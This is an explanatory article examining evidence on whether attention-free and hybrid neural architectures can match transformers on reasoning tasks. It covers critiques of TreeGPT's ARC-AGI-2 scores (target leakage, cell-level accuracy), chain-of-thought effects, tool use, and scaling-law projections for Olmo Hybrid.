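The last two rows are identical, so one right-to-left step delivers the correct prediction. The network only has to learn to copy the token to the right. This works equally well on puzzles it has never seen, so a high validation score wouldn't reveal the problem. Copying fails when the network has to generate an answer itself, because the token to the right doesn't exist yet.

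This problem, called target leakage, would explain how TreeGPT could do so well after only 1,500 training steps, since copying a neighbour is much easier to learn than hundreds of different puzzle rules. This is an inference from the design, and it holds only if the input contains the answer during evaluation. A two-way network is legitimate if the answer cells start out blank, as they do in TRM.

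Blank cells wouldn't explain TreeGPT's score, however. In the middle of a large blank grid, all nine tokens in the window are blank, whatever the puzzle. Position encodings could indicate where a cell is in the grid, but not which colour belongs there. For most grids, a network that worked as TreeGPT's equations describe could get nearly every cell right only if the input contained some of the answer.

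### Correct cells and correct grids

The score may also be a percentage of correct cells, rather than correct grids. Most ARC grids contain large areas of one colour, which makes individual cells easy to predict. Suppose the correct answer is a black 10 × 10 grid with a red 3 × 3 square in the middle, and a program always predicts that a cell has the same colour as the one before it, starting with black. If it is given the true colours of the earlier cells, it makes two mistakes in each row of the square, one on entering it and one on leaving it, so it gets 94 of the 100 cells right without using the puzzle's rule. If it has to generate the grid from its own predictions, it makes every cell black, which fails to solve the puzzle but still gets 91% of the cells right.

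If each cell is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance that a whole grid of $n$ cells is right is $p^n$. At 99% per cell, this gives:

| Grid | Cells | Chance that every cell is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 37% |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 2% |
| 30 × 30 | 900 | 0.01% |

If errors were independent, the network would need to get 99.99% of cells right to get 99% of 10 × 10 grids entirely right. Real errors tend to cluster, so the table is only a guide. A token accuracy of 99% could mean an exact accuracy of zero, if every 10 × 10 grid has one wrong cell, or of 99%, if 99 out of 100 grids are perfect and every cell in the other is wrong.

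Padding can make the number even less informative. Programs often pad small grids to a fixed size so they can process many at once. If a program pads a 10 × 10 grid to 30 × 30 and counts every position toward accuracy, 800 of the 900 tokens are filler. A network that gets all the filler right and nine real cells wrong then scores 99% overall, but only 91% on the real cells.

TreeGPT's abstract doesn't say whether its 99% is the share of correct cells or correct grids. It separately reports 100% "token-level accuracy" on selected samples, so token accuracy was at least one of the measures used. Leakage and counting by cell could also both have occurred.

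### Conflicting numbers and descriptions

TreeGPT's abstract and conclusion describe different networks. In the abstract, TreeGPT is attention-free, has 3.16 million parameters and scores 99%. In the conclusion, it is a hybrid with transformer-based attention, has 1.5 million parameters and scores 96%. The conclusion may be left over from an earlier version, but then it is unclear which experiments used which design. The text also contradicts the ablation table, which is meant to show how much each component contributes.

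The TreeGPT paper lists as a limitation that the network needs well-structured abstract syntax trees as input. These trees represent the structure of program code. But ARC grids don't come with syntax trees, and the paper's abstract mentions only connections between neighbouring tokens.

Some of the scores that TreeGPT's table lists for other systems seem to come from the easier ARC-AGI-1. The table gives 43% for a program-writing method that Ryan Greenblatt published in 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 existed. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* reports that score for ARC-AGI-Pub, the public leaderboard of the original benchmark. The table also gives 52% for SOAR, a language model that improves its own program-writing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists that score under ARC-AGI-1.

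Scores can be much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 fell from 53.0% on the first version to 3.0% on the second, and the ARChitects' 2024 competition entry fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. A score of 43% or 52% on the first version therefore doesn't predict a system's score on the second. The mistake makes the other systems look better than they are, so it doesn't inflate TreeGPT's lead, but it does suggest that nobody ran the compared systems under the same conditions.

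### The Asterisk Operator and its 100%

Later in September 2025, Li presented the Asterisk Operator as a mathematical formalization of TreeGPT and reported even better results:

| Network | Parameters | Reported accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 million | 0% (eval pass@1) | 24 hours |
| TreeGPT | 3.16 million | 99% | 1.5 hours |
| Asterisk Operator, distilled from TreeGPT | 6 million | 100% | 0.5 hours |
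| Asterisk Operator, trained directly | 5.9 million | 100% | 0.3 hours |

Only the transformer's score is labelled "eval pass@1", which normally means the network must produce a correct answer on its first attempt. A small transformer could plausibly score 0% on ARC-AGI-2 by that measure. Li lists exact grid accuracy, colour token accuracy and structural similarity as measures but doesn't say which one gives 99% and 100%. If those scores count correct cells predicted with the true answer in the input, the table compares results from two different tests. A transformer scored by cell might also have got over 90%, since repeating the previous colour can achieve that. Li also describes the gain over transformers as 90%, which doesn't fit a rise from 0% to 100%.

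Small transformers can do much better than 0% on ARC puzzles. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a transformer with 50 million parameters scored 47.75% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts, after further training at test time. That network is about eight times as large as Li's baseline and the benchmark is easier, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, Li's table doesn't show that attention caused the baseline to fail.

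Counting correct cells instead of correct grids can't explain a true 100%, because if every cell is right, every grid is right too. It could explain a figure rounded up to 100%, because at 99.6% per cell, about 80% of 20 × 20 grids would still contain a mistake. Leakage could explain even a true 100%. The directly trained version makes leakage more likely, because it reached its score after 300 training steps and has no position encodings, so it can't tell apart two blank cells with the same surroundings.

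The distilled version has another problem. The vectors $E$, a projection of TreeGPT's token vectors, serve both as the operator's input and as its target. The training error is

$$\lVert \ast^{(K)}(E)-E\rVert^2,$$

where $\ast^{(K)}$ means applying the operator $K$ times. The operator can reduce this error to zero by returning its input unchanged. If the input includes the answer, returning it unchanged also gives perfect accuracy.

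Li's convergence theorem is hard to reconcile with solving puzzles at all. It applies to updates that bring any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor at each step, and it proves that such a network ends up in the same final state wherever it starts. Li measured a factor of 0.76 and found that the network settled after about 15 steps. But the colours of a puzzle enter the network as its starting state. Two puzzles with the same layout and different colours would therefore converge to the same result. After 15 steps, the difference between them would have shrunk to at most

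$$0.76^{15}\approx 1.6\%$$

of its original size. The part of the network that reads out the answer could in principle amplify what remains, but more steps would leave even less. The theorem is reassuring about stability, yet a network that behaved as it describes would steadily lose the information it needs.

Li also tested the operator on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell's next state depends only on the cells around it, and reports 99.77% accuracy after ten steps. Local messages suit this task because the same local rule applies to every cell. But in ARC, the network first has to find the rule by comparing whole grids.

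The follow-up comes from the same author as TreeGPT, and one version starts from TreeGPT's own vectors, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. *Asterisk* (OzTianlu) describes a later language model from the same laboratory, but that model doesn't support the attention-free claim either, because it runs ordinary attention alongside the operator in all 30 layers. The operator now updates each token separately, so it no longer passes messages between neighbours. The model's scores of 54.5% on ARC-Easy and 28.8% on ARC-Challenge come from a test of science questions that is unrelated to ARC-AGI-2.

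### What would establish the claim

TreeGPT calls its findings preliminary in the abstract and says they need further investigation on other tasks and datasets. It also acknowledges in the limitations section that its evaluation focuses mainly on ARC-AGI-2. Both caveats are about how far the result generalizes, not whether the 99% is a valid ARC score. In the follow-up, however, Li says TreeGPT's success proved that attention is unnecessary for complex reasoning.

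It is also unclear which puzzles the 99% was measured on. Researchers often make a "validation set" by holding back part of the training data. Chollet and colleagues say that ARC-AGI-2's public training set isn't meant for evaluation, since it includes tasks that most people solved easily and its difficulty isn't calibrated. If the program makes rotated or recoloured copies of each puzzle before splitting the data, copies of the same puzzle can also end up in both parts, so the network is tested on versions of puzzles it trained on.

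The official protocol avoids these problems by scoring whole grids on hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, one semi-private and one private. Only the semi-private tasks have passed through commercial AI services, so they could have leaked. Hidden tasks matter even for honest results. Vahdati and colleagues found that, on average, systems scored about 11 points lower on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks than on its public ones.

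Testing a network with 3.16 million parameters this way would take little compute. Even a score of 20% on the private tasks would be important, because it would be more than twice TRM's public score with less than half the parameters, and close to the 24% that won the 2025 competition. Without such a test, TreeGPT's result is no evidence that attention-free networks can match transformers on ARC-AGI-2.

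A reader can check any similarly surprising result on a structured task in much the same way:

- Find out whether the score counts symbols, whole answers or tasks, and how many tasks it covers. In the survey by Vahdati and colleagues, ARC systems tested on fewer than 100 tasks averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on more.
- Work out how far information can travel in the network, and compare that with the distance to the information it needs.
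- Make the network generate the complete answer with no part of the correct one in its input.
- Swap the worked examples for those of another task. If the score doesn't fall, the network isn't inferring the rule from them.
- Score the baselines in the same way on the same version of the benchmark, and include a trivial rule such as repeating the previous cell.
- Check that the training data contains no altered copies of the test puzzles.

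## Testing language models that write out their reasoning

When a language model writes out a chain of thought before answering, each token it writes becomes part of its input. This changes the comparison between architectures, because the model can store intermediate results in the text and use them later. A network with a fixed number of layers also gets another pass through those layers for every token it writes.

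### What written steps do for each architecture

A transformer probably can't track the five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single pass. It can do so if it writes down the order of the cups after each swap: C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. Each line is the previous one with two letters exchanged, so the thousandth line takes no more layers than the first. Mozer and colleagues explain that writing turns a state held in the upper layers into tokens that the lower layers can read. They still consider this a poor remedy for inferences that people make without deliberate thought, such as which kind of bank a story means, because the model has to use tokens on them. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) points out, however, that a transformer with enough written steps can in principle solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial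 time.

Reasoning models depend heavily on the reasoning they write out. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), deleting the chain of thought and forcing an immediate answer lowered the accuracy of open-weight models on mathematics benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as deleting the chain did. When the experimenters cut the chain short, accuracy depended on how often the remaining part already stated the answer. The test therefore shows that models take their answers from the chain, but it gives less evidence about how much the early steps help the later ones.

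A recurrent network also reads its own steps, but they pass through the same fixed-size state as everything else. Suppose the task is to write a list that starts with 1, in which each later number is the sum of the previous number and the one halfway back:

$$a_k=a_{k-1}+a_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}.$$

The list begins 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 18. To write 18, the network must add the 13 it has just written and the 5 from four places back. For the hundredth number it needs the fiftieth, so its state has to hold about half of what it has written so far. It could instead recompute the old numbers from the start, but this would take many more steps. A transformer can look up the earlier numbers in its cache. If each number depended only on the previous two, a small state would be enough.

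Ren, Li and Liu (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, study problems like this one, which a program solves by building up a table of smaller results. They conclude that a Mamba able to solve all such problems would need about as much computation as a transformer, and that it saves computation only when each result depends on recent ones. Part of their argument gives conditions that are enough for a Mamba layer of fixed size to retrieve an item. These are much harder to meet than the corresponding conditions for attention, but this doesn't prove that Mamba fails, because a network might retrieve the item in some other way.

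Wen and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, written steps let recurrent networks solve problems they otherwise couldn't, but the networks still can't retrieve items from a long enough input. This limit also affects tasks that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a graph, given as a list of connections, is a tree. Suppose that before the last connection, the nodes form two separate clusters. The last connection completes a tree if it joins the clusters, but makes a loop if both its ends are in the same one. The network therefore has to store which nodes are in the same cluster. Writing steps afterwards doesn't help if its state has already lost this information.

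In experiments by Wen and colleagues, small Mamba and transformer models both failed this task without written steps. With written steps, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. They consider this consistent with their theorem, but a tree of 64 nodes has only 63 connections, which take at most 756 bits to store. As in the recall tests, the state probably had enough room, and the network hadn't learned to use it well. Newer designs have reduced the problem but not removed it. *M²RNN* (2026) still describes a significant gap between linear recurrent networks and transformers in retrieving information from context.

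### Why a hybrid may need fewer written steps

Written steps cost time and memory, so an architecture that needs fewer of them has an advantage even if both can reach the answer. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves such an advantage for hybrids on a task that combines parity with recall. The network reads a list of bits $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ and then an index $j$, and has to compute

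$$Y_j\oplus(Y_1\oplus\dots\oplus Y_n),$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the index 2, the list contains three ones, so its parity is 1. The second bit is 0, and the answer is $0\oplus1=1$.

A transformer can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and then look up the second bit. A GDN layer can keep the parity in its state without writing anything, but it must read all the bits before it can determine which one it needs. A hybrid can use a GDN layer for the parity and two attention layers to find the index and fetch the bit, so it needs no written steps.

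Steifer shows that the number of steps an attention-only network needs must grow at least as fast as some power of the input length. For pure GDN, no number of steps is enough unless the state has at least $n-1$ bits, because almost every list gives a different set of answers as the index varies. The only exception is when $n$ is odd. Flipping every bit then also flips the parity, so a list and its opposite give the same answers. The state can be the same for both lists in such a pair but must otherwise differ, so it needs at least $2^{n-1}$ possible values.

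Unlike Merrill and colleagues' theorem about hybrids, this one doesn't assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, but it does assume that every stored number has a fixed number of bits. With numbers that grow along the sequence, a transformer can compute parity in one pass. The task gives each bit twice so that a GDN layer without negative eigenvalues can track parity by applying a different update to each copy.

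The theorem does not determine how much writing a hybrid would save in practice. If the power were 0.1, for example, an input of a million tokens might need only about four written tokens. Real reasoning chains also contain much more than parity calculations.

### Falcon Mamba and Olmo 3

Falcon Mamba 7B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2024, is one of the largest attention-free language models with published reasoning scores. In their work on Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

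| Test | Falcon Mamba 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 57.1 | 75.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.2 | 40.1 |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 33.7 | 54.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 42.8 | 64.0 |

The transformer leads by about 20 points in every row. But the models were trained on different texts, and Merrill and colleagues warn that this makes such comparisons less meaningful for judging architectures. Olmo 3's scores show how much the data can matter. At the end of its main training, it averaged 23.3 on the mathematics tests, ten points below Falcon Mamba's final score. Further training on selected data raised its average to 59.8, and training on long texts then lowered it to 54.6.

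In *Falcon Mamba* (2024), Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues report that the model's GSM8K score also rose greatly in the last phase of training, from 21.8 to 52.5. That phase combined better data with a falling learning rate. For both models, late training changed the mathematics scores by more than the difference between the two models' scores. The table therefore shows that Falcon Mamba is weaker, but not how much of the difference is due to its lack of attention.

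Zuo and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba with transformers from the same period and got a more favourable result. Falcon Mamba scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K (52.5 against 47.9) but lower on the hardest MATH problems (3.6 against 4.6). They suggest that data and training matter more than architecture. Their comparison can't establish this either, because these models also had different training data.

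Long chains of thought may be harder for Falcon Mamba than these tests suggest. On RULER, a collection of long-text tests, its score fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to 4.7 at 32,000 and zero at 64,000, where Olmo 3 still scored about 70. Falcon Mamba had trained on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, so the drop is partly a failure to generalize to longer inputs.

### An attention-free model trained on hard problems

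In *Scaling Reasoning without Attention*, Zhao, Wu and Kong (2025) tested whether better training could make an attention-free model good at competition mathematics. They produced PromptCoT-Mamba by further training Mamba Codestral, a 7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from Mistral, in two phases.

In the first phase, the model learned from 1.88 million mathematics and programming problems with worked solutions by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. The second phase added 256,000 harder problems made with PromptCoT, a method in which a language model receives a set of concepts, writes an explanation of how an expert might combine them, and then writes a problem based on that explanation. This phase also included 478,000 examples from two existing collections.

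The table compares the result with those of other models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and on AIME, an American school competition. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each AIME problem and averaged the results.

| Model | Architecture | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptCoT-Mamba-7B | Attention-free | 84.6 | 35.2 | 24.6 |
| Version trained only on mathematics | Attention-free | 88.0 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
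| S1.1-7B | Transformer | 82.0 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Sky-T1-7B | Transformer | 85.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Transformer | 89.0 | 32.6 | 24.0 |

On AIME 2024, PromptCoT-Mamba clearly beat the transformers of its size in this table, but its lead over Gemma 3 27B was less than one problem out of 30.

The comparison left out stronger transformers of similar size. *M1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a score of 50.4 on AIME 2024 for R1-Llama-8B, a transformer trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) gives 31.3, 43.3 and 56.7 for three transformers with 7 billion parameters that were also trained on other models' solutions. PromptCoT-Mamba scored 35.2, higher than one of these four transformers and lower than the other three.

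The training data made a large difference. Without the second phase, the model scored only 11.7 on AIME 2024. Using just OpenThoughts, one of the two first-phase collections, gave 19.2, which suggests that the programming examples in the other collection had hurt the model's mathematics. Consistent with this, the version trained only on mathematics did better on every mathematics test and worse on every programming test.

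Zhao and colleagues didn't train a transformer with the same recipe, so the effects of architecture and data can't be separated in their scores. Their results show that a model without attention can solve competition problems through long written reasoning. The model also generated text up to 3.66 times as fast as S1.1-7B on a graphics card limited to 24 GB of memory, and up to 1.69 times as fast with 72 GB. That speed could matter when a program generates many solutions and takes a vote.

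M1 is sometimes relevant to the same question, but it isn't attention-free. Wang and colleagues built it by converting Llama 3.2 3B, and 6 of its 28 layers still use attention. It scored 23.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 28.9 for a transformer half its size that had much more mathematics training. With a vote among 32 solutions, M1's score rose to 45.0.

### Teaching Olmo Hybrid to reason at length

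The comparison between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture, although it tests a hybrid rather than an attention-free model. Before training on long reasoning, the hybrid averaged 55.1 on mathematics, slightly ahead of Olmo 3 at 54.6. Merrill and colleagues then trained it on nearly the same examples of written reasoning as Olmo 3. The main change was that they added examples in which the model uses tools.

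| Test after training on written reasoning | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| PopQA (knowledge) | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 37.8 | 35.1 |

The hybrid kept its lead on knowledge but fell behind on all four mathematics tests, though by only about one problem on AIME 2024. Two more training stages then taught the models to answer without a long chain of thought first, after which the gap on AIME 2024 grew to 13.4 points (10.1 against 23.5).

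Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training examples, which they had chosen for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well. They note that the strongest teacher's solutions don't always produce the best student, and that the most useful examples may depend on the student.

They also found that the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some speed optimizations that slightly change how the software rounds numbers. These rounding differences have little chance to build up in an attention layer, but they can compound in a GDN layer, much as small errors did in the state-tracking tests. Storing the GDN state in 32-bit precision brought the scores back to about where they were without the optimizations, which supports this explanation.

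But rounding may not explain the AIME gap, because Merrill and colleagues had found settings that avoided the sharp drop. They say only that further improvements to the software could narrow the gap.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) present evidence for a mismatch between data and architecture in *Architecture-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Makes Sliding-Window Attention Competitive in Math Reasoning*. They converted a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens. This network isn't attention-free, but its memory has a fixed size, like that of a recurrent network.

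After training on ready-made solutions, the version with a window of 8,000 tokens scored 6.1 points below the original architecture on average. Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which each model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. After 900 steps of this training for both models, the gap was 0.4 points. With a window of 2,000 tokens, the gap shrank from 17.8 points to 6.3. The sliding-window models also did better when they learned from solutions written by a sliding-window model.

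This explanation could apply to PromptCoT-Mamba, which was trained on other models' solutions without reinforcement learning. It fits Olmo Hybrid less well, because that model's GDN layers replaced only the sliding-window layers of Olmo 3. The hybrid therefore has as many full-attention layers as the transformer and can still look up any earlier step. If the training examples don't suit Olmo Hybrid, distant references are probably not the reason.

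Merrill and colleagues had only begun to explore reinforcement learning for the hybrid. They estimated that generating the necessary solutions at a context length of 32,000 tokens would take 58,900 GPU-hours with one of the safe software settings, compared with 73,800 for Olmo 3. The hybrid generates more slowly, but its smaller cache lets it run on fewer GPUs, so its total is lower.

### Letting the model use outside memory

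A recurrent model can also avoid its memory limit by using tools. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, first proves that written reasoning alone isn't enough. As with copying, a fixed-size state allows only a limited number of different answers, so the model must eventually fail on any task where the number of possible answers keeps growing with problem length, such as addition. A single tool call doesn't solve this, because the model still has to produce the whole answer from its state afterwards.

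With repeated tool calls, a model can add numbers of any length, because it never has to store more than two digits and a carry at once. To add 47 and 85, for example, it can place a pointer on the last digit of each number and read 7 and 5. It writes 2, carries 1, moves both pointers left, and reads 4 and 8. Adding these to the carry gives 13, which completes the answer, 132.

Mamba learned this method from numbers of up to five digits and then added thousand-digit numbers without a mistake. The transformers trained the same way failed on longer numbers. For three other tasks, the next table shows the largest problem on which each network still scored about 5% or more, followed by its accuracy at that size. Training problems went up to 10 digits, 10 logic operations or variables, and 8 disks.

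| Network | Multiplication by one digit | Logic circuits | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (98%) | 12 (49%) |
| LSTM | 500 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 (79%) | 1,000 (5%) | 8 (100%) |
| Mistral (sliding-window transformer) | 13 (25%) | 500 (9%) | 8 (100%) |

The training examples spelled out every step of the right algorithm, so the networks had to carry out a procedure rather than discover one. The reason the transformers failed is also unclear. The sliding-window transformer has fixed-size memory, like Mamba, yet it did no better than Pythia on most of these tasks, so growing memory can't fully explain the failures. Position encoding may again be part of the reason.

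Malach and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, repairing a program by passing a variable through a chain of functions. They fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on about 100,000 repairs per method, in programs of up to 16 functions. When the models imitated the work of a larger coding model, Pythia did better on small programs, getting over 90% correct. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, but only if it had learned to run the code and fix it a few files at a time. It failed on large programs if it had to read all the files before writing any changes.

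Wen and colleagues likewise found that a search tool brought both Mamba and the transformer close to perfect accuracy on the tree task. They also proved that such a tool, or a single attention layer at the end of the network, lets a recurrent model with written steps solve every polynomial-time problem. In both cases, the retrieval happens outside the recurrent layers. The tool results are therefore evidence that an attention-free model can be part of a capable system, but not that it can recall as much as a transformer by itself.

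### Which large models have dropped attention

Developers of large open models have adopted hybrids much more than attention-free networks. Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Nemotron 3 Nano, all from 2025, are hybrids, as are Qwen 3.5 and Olmo Hybrid from 2026. About a quarter of Kimi Linear's layers use attention, as do about 15% of Nemotron 3 Nano's.

Kimi Linear averaged 68.5 on the mathematics tests that Merrill and colleagues used, slightly above the 67.2 of Qwen3 8B, a transformer. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. The attention-free models in the comparison, Falcon Mamba and xLSTM 7B, averaged 33.7 and 18.3, though xLSTM 7B was trained on only about 2 trillion tokens.

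None of the leading open models in that comparison is attention-free. It is harder to tell whether the strongest closed models are, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish few details of their architectures.

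## Telling a limit of architecture from a lack of training

A network may fail a reasoning test because no setting of its weights would pass, or because suitable weights exist but training didn't find them. More data or a better learning rate can fix a failure of training, but a limit of the architecture requires a different design. A low score alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers have to vary the training, the network and the inputs, and see which changes help.

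### What each explanation predicts

| Change | If the architecture is the limit | If training is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More data, pretraining or a better optimiser | The network still fails on long enough inputs | The failure shrinks or disappears |
| A larger network of the same design | The failure moves to longer inputs | The failure may disappear at every length |
| Longer inputs | Accuracy eventually collapses, whatever lengths the network trained on | Accuracy recovers once training includes longer inputs |
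| A small change to the suspect part of the design | The failure disappears under the same training | The change makes little difference |

These predictions overlap because a larger network can succeed on short inputs despite an architectural limit. If each layer merges updates in pairs, ten layers can follow 1,024 updates and twenty can follow about a million. On a test with 2,000 updates, the twenty-layer network would succeed where the ten-layer one failed. The failure would then seem to be a matter of scale, even though the larger network would also fail once the input was long enough.

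Falling accuracy on longer inputs doesn't prove that the architecture is limited, since accumulated errors and shortcuts can also cause it. If a design change improves accuracy, it may only have made training easier, without letting the network express anything new. The best control is a similar change that doesn't alter the network's expressive power.

Both explanations can be true at once. An architecture may be able to express a solution, but only with weights that training rarely finds. The failure then comes from training, but another architecture would have avoided it.

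### The same text at seven sizes

If an architectural limit affects ordinary language modelling, it should persist as networks grow. For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues compared a transformer, pure Mamba-2 and pure GDN at seven sizes, with the same mix of training text and the same optimiser settings for all three. The table shows bits per byte on mathematics, code and question answering. This is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of the correct text, so lower is better.

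| Nominal size | 60M | 100M | 190M | 370M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 1.037 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 1.036 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| GDN | 1.080 | 0.990 | 0.895 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |

Mamba-2 starts level with the transformer and is only 0.003 behind at 760 million parameters, but it is 0.036 behind at 1 billion, the last size. One would expect a widening gap if the architecture were holding Mamba-2 back. But each entry comes from a single training run, so one poor run at 1 billion could also account for most of the gap.

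A hybrid with three Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer shows a similar jump. It beat the transformer at the six smaller sizes, but at 1 billion parameters it scored 0.698 and fell behind. A lack of attention therefore can't fully explain Mamba-2's result. The shared optimiser settings may have suited Mamba-2 badly at the largest size.

GDN leads at every labelled size, but its lead shrinks from 0.075 to 0.005. Part of the lead comes from its higher parameter counts. The GDN model labelled 370M has 574 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens to vectors. The transformer labelled 600M has 548 million and scored 0.781 to that GDN model's 0.795 (lower is better), although the two may have trained on different amounts of text. The runs therefore provide no evidence that the lack of attention hurts GDN on average, but they don't show that GDN is better than a transformer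 of equal size.

### Projecting to larger models

To estimate what would happen at larger sizes, Merrill and colleagues fitted a curve to each architecture's results:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

$L$ is the average prediction error, or loss, on 11 collections of text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite network and finite data. For the transformer, the fitted $\beta$ is 0.213, so halving the data term takes about 26 times as many training tokens.

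Each curve is based on 35 measurements, five at each of seven model sizes, with between 10 and 160 training tokens per parameter. Merrill and colleagues needed only one long run per size because they lowered the learning rate to zero at five points along the way and measured a finished model each time.

Solving the equation for $D$ gives the amount of text a model of a given size needs to reach a chosen loss:

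$$D=\left(\frac{B}{L-E-A/N^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta} .$$

The projections below are for pure GDN at a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the experiment. A saving above 1 means that GDN needs less text than the transformer.

| Parameters | Tokens, transformer | Tokens, GDN | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 777 billion | 950 billion | 0.82 | 0.45–2.50 |
| 3 billion | 90 billion | 80 billion | 1.13 | 0.77–1.63 |
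| 7 billion | 35 billion | 27 billion | 1.30 | 0.68–2.30 |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 1.70 | 0.57–4.23 |

The saving seems to grow steadily with size, but every interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no saving. The larger sizes are also far outside the experiment's range. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the target after training on about one token for every eight parameters, whereas the models used to fit the curve were trained on at least ten tokens per parameter.

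Which model is predicted to do better with unlimited resources also depends on how one fits the curve. With all five numbers free, $E$ is 1.46 for GDN and 1.65 for the transformer, which favors GDN. Merrill and colleagues also fitted the curves with both exponents fixed at 0.22, which narrows the intervals. In that fit, $E$ is 1.61 for GDN and 1.55 for the transformer, which favors the transformer.

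The fits predicted the loss of two finished 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, to within 0.3%. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the error was 1.7%, or about 0.03, nearly as large as the 0.04 advantage the curves predict for GDN at a comparable scale. Merrill and colleagues had no large pure GDN model to check. Their firmest result is that the hybrid's $B$ was about 12% lower than the transformer's in the fixed-exponent fit. The intervals for those two values don't overlap, but the interval for pure GDN does overlap with the transformer's.

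### Could expressive power explain data efficiency?

Merrill and colleagues also offer a theory of why a more expressive architecture might learn from less text. It builds on the idea that language modelling consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare, and that a network learns each one after seeing enough examples. The loss falls smoothly because the network keeps learning rarer tasks.

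Suppose a task occurs once in every million tokens of text. If a network that can express the exact rule learns it from 1,000 examples, it needs a billion tokens. A network that can't express the rule may still memorise the common cases, but if this takes 10,000 examples, it needs ten billion tokens.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of tasks that the architecture can't express, $T$ the number of examples an expressible task takes, and $T'$ the number for an inexpressible one. In the version of the theory that best fits the scaling results, the data coefficient is

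$$B\propto(1-\varepsilon)\,T^{\beta}+\varepsilon\,T'^{\beta} .$$

If a tenth of all tasks are inexpressible and each takes ten times as many examples, the coefficient $B$ rises by about 7% when $\beta=0.22$. The model then needs about a third more text to reach the same loss.

This version makes it harder to tell whether a network fails because of its architecture or because it had too little training. It assumes that, given enough data, a network does as well on tasks its architecture can't express as on tasks it can. A limit of the architecture would then look the same as slow learning, at least on the inputs that occur in ordinary text.

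Hybrids with GDN layers had lower loss than hybrids with Mamba-2 layers at every size, which supports the theory. But a more direct test is evidence against it. Removing negative eigenvalues from pure GDN reduces its ability to track state, so its loss should rise if the theory is right. At 1 billion parameters, the loss on the evaluation tasks instead fell slightly, from 0.677 to 0.674 bits per byte, and it also fell at five of the six smaller sizes.

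Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They suggest that GDN may scale well for some other reason, or that even without negative eigenvalues it may be able to express some problems that transformers can't. Long state tracking may also be too rare in ordinary text to affect the average.

### Why average loss is a poor measure of reasoning

The eigenvalue experiment shows that average loss can reveal little about a particular skill. Removing negative eigenvalues changed the loss by 0.003, but it lowered accuracy at 128 updates from 100% to 22% in the small networks trained to follow variables through code.

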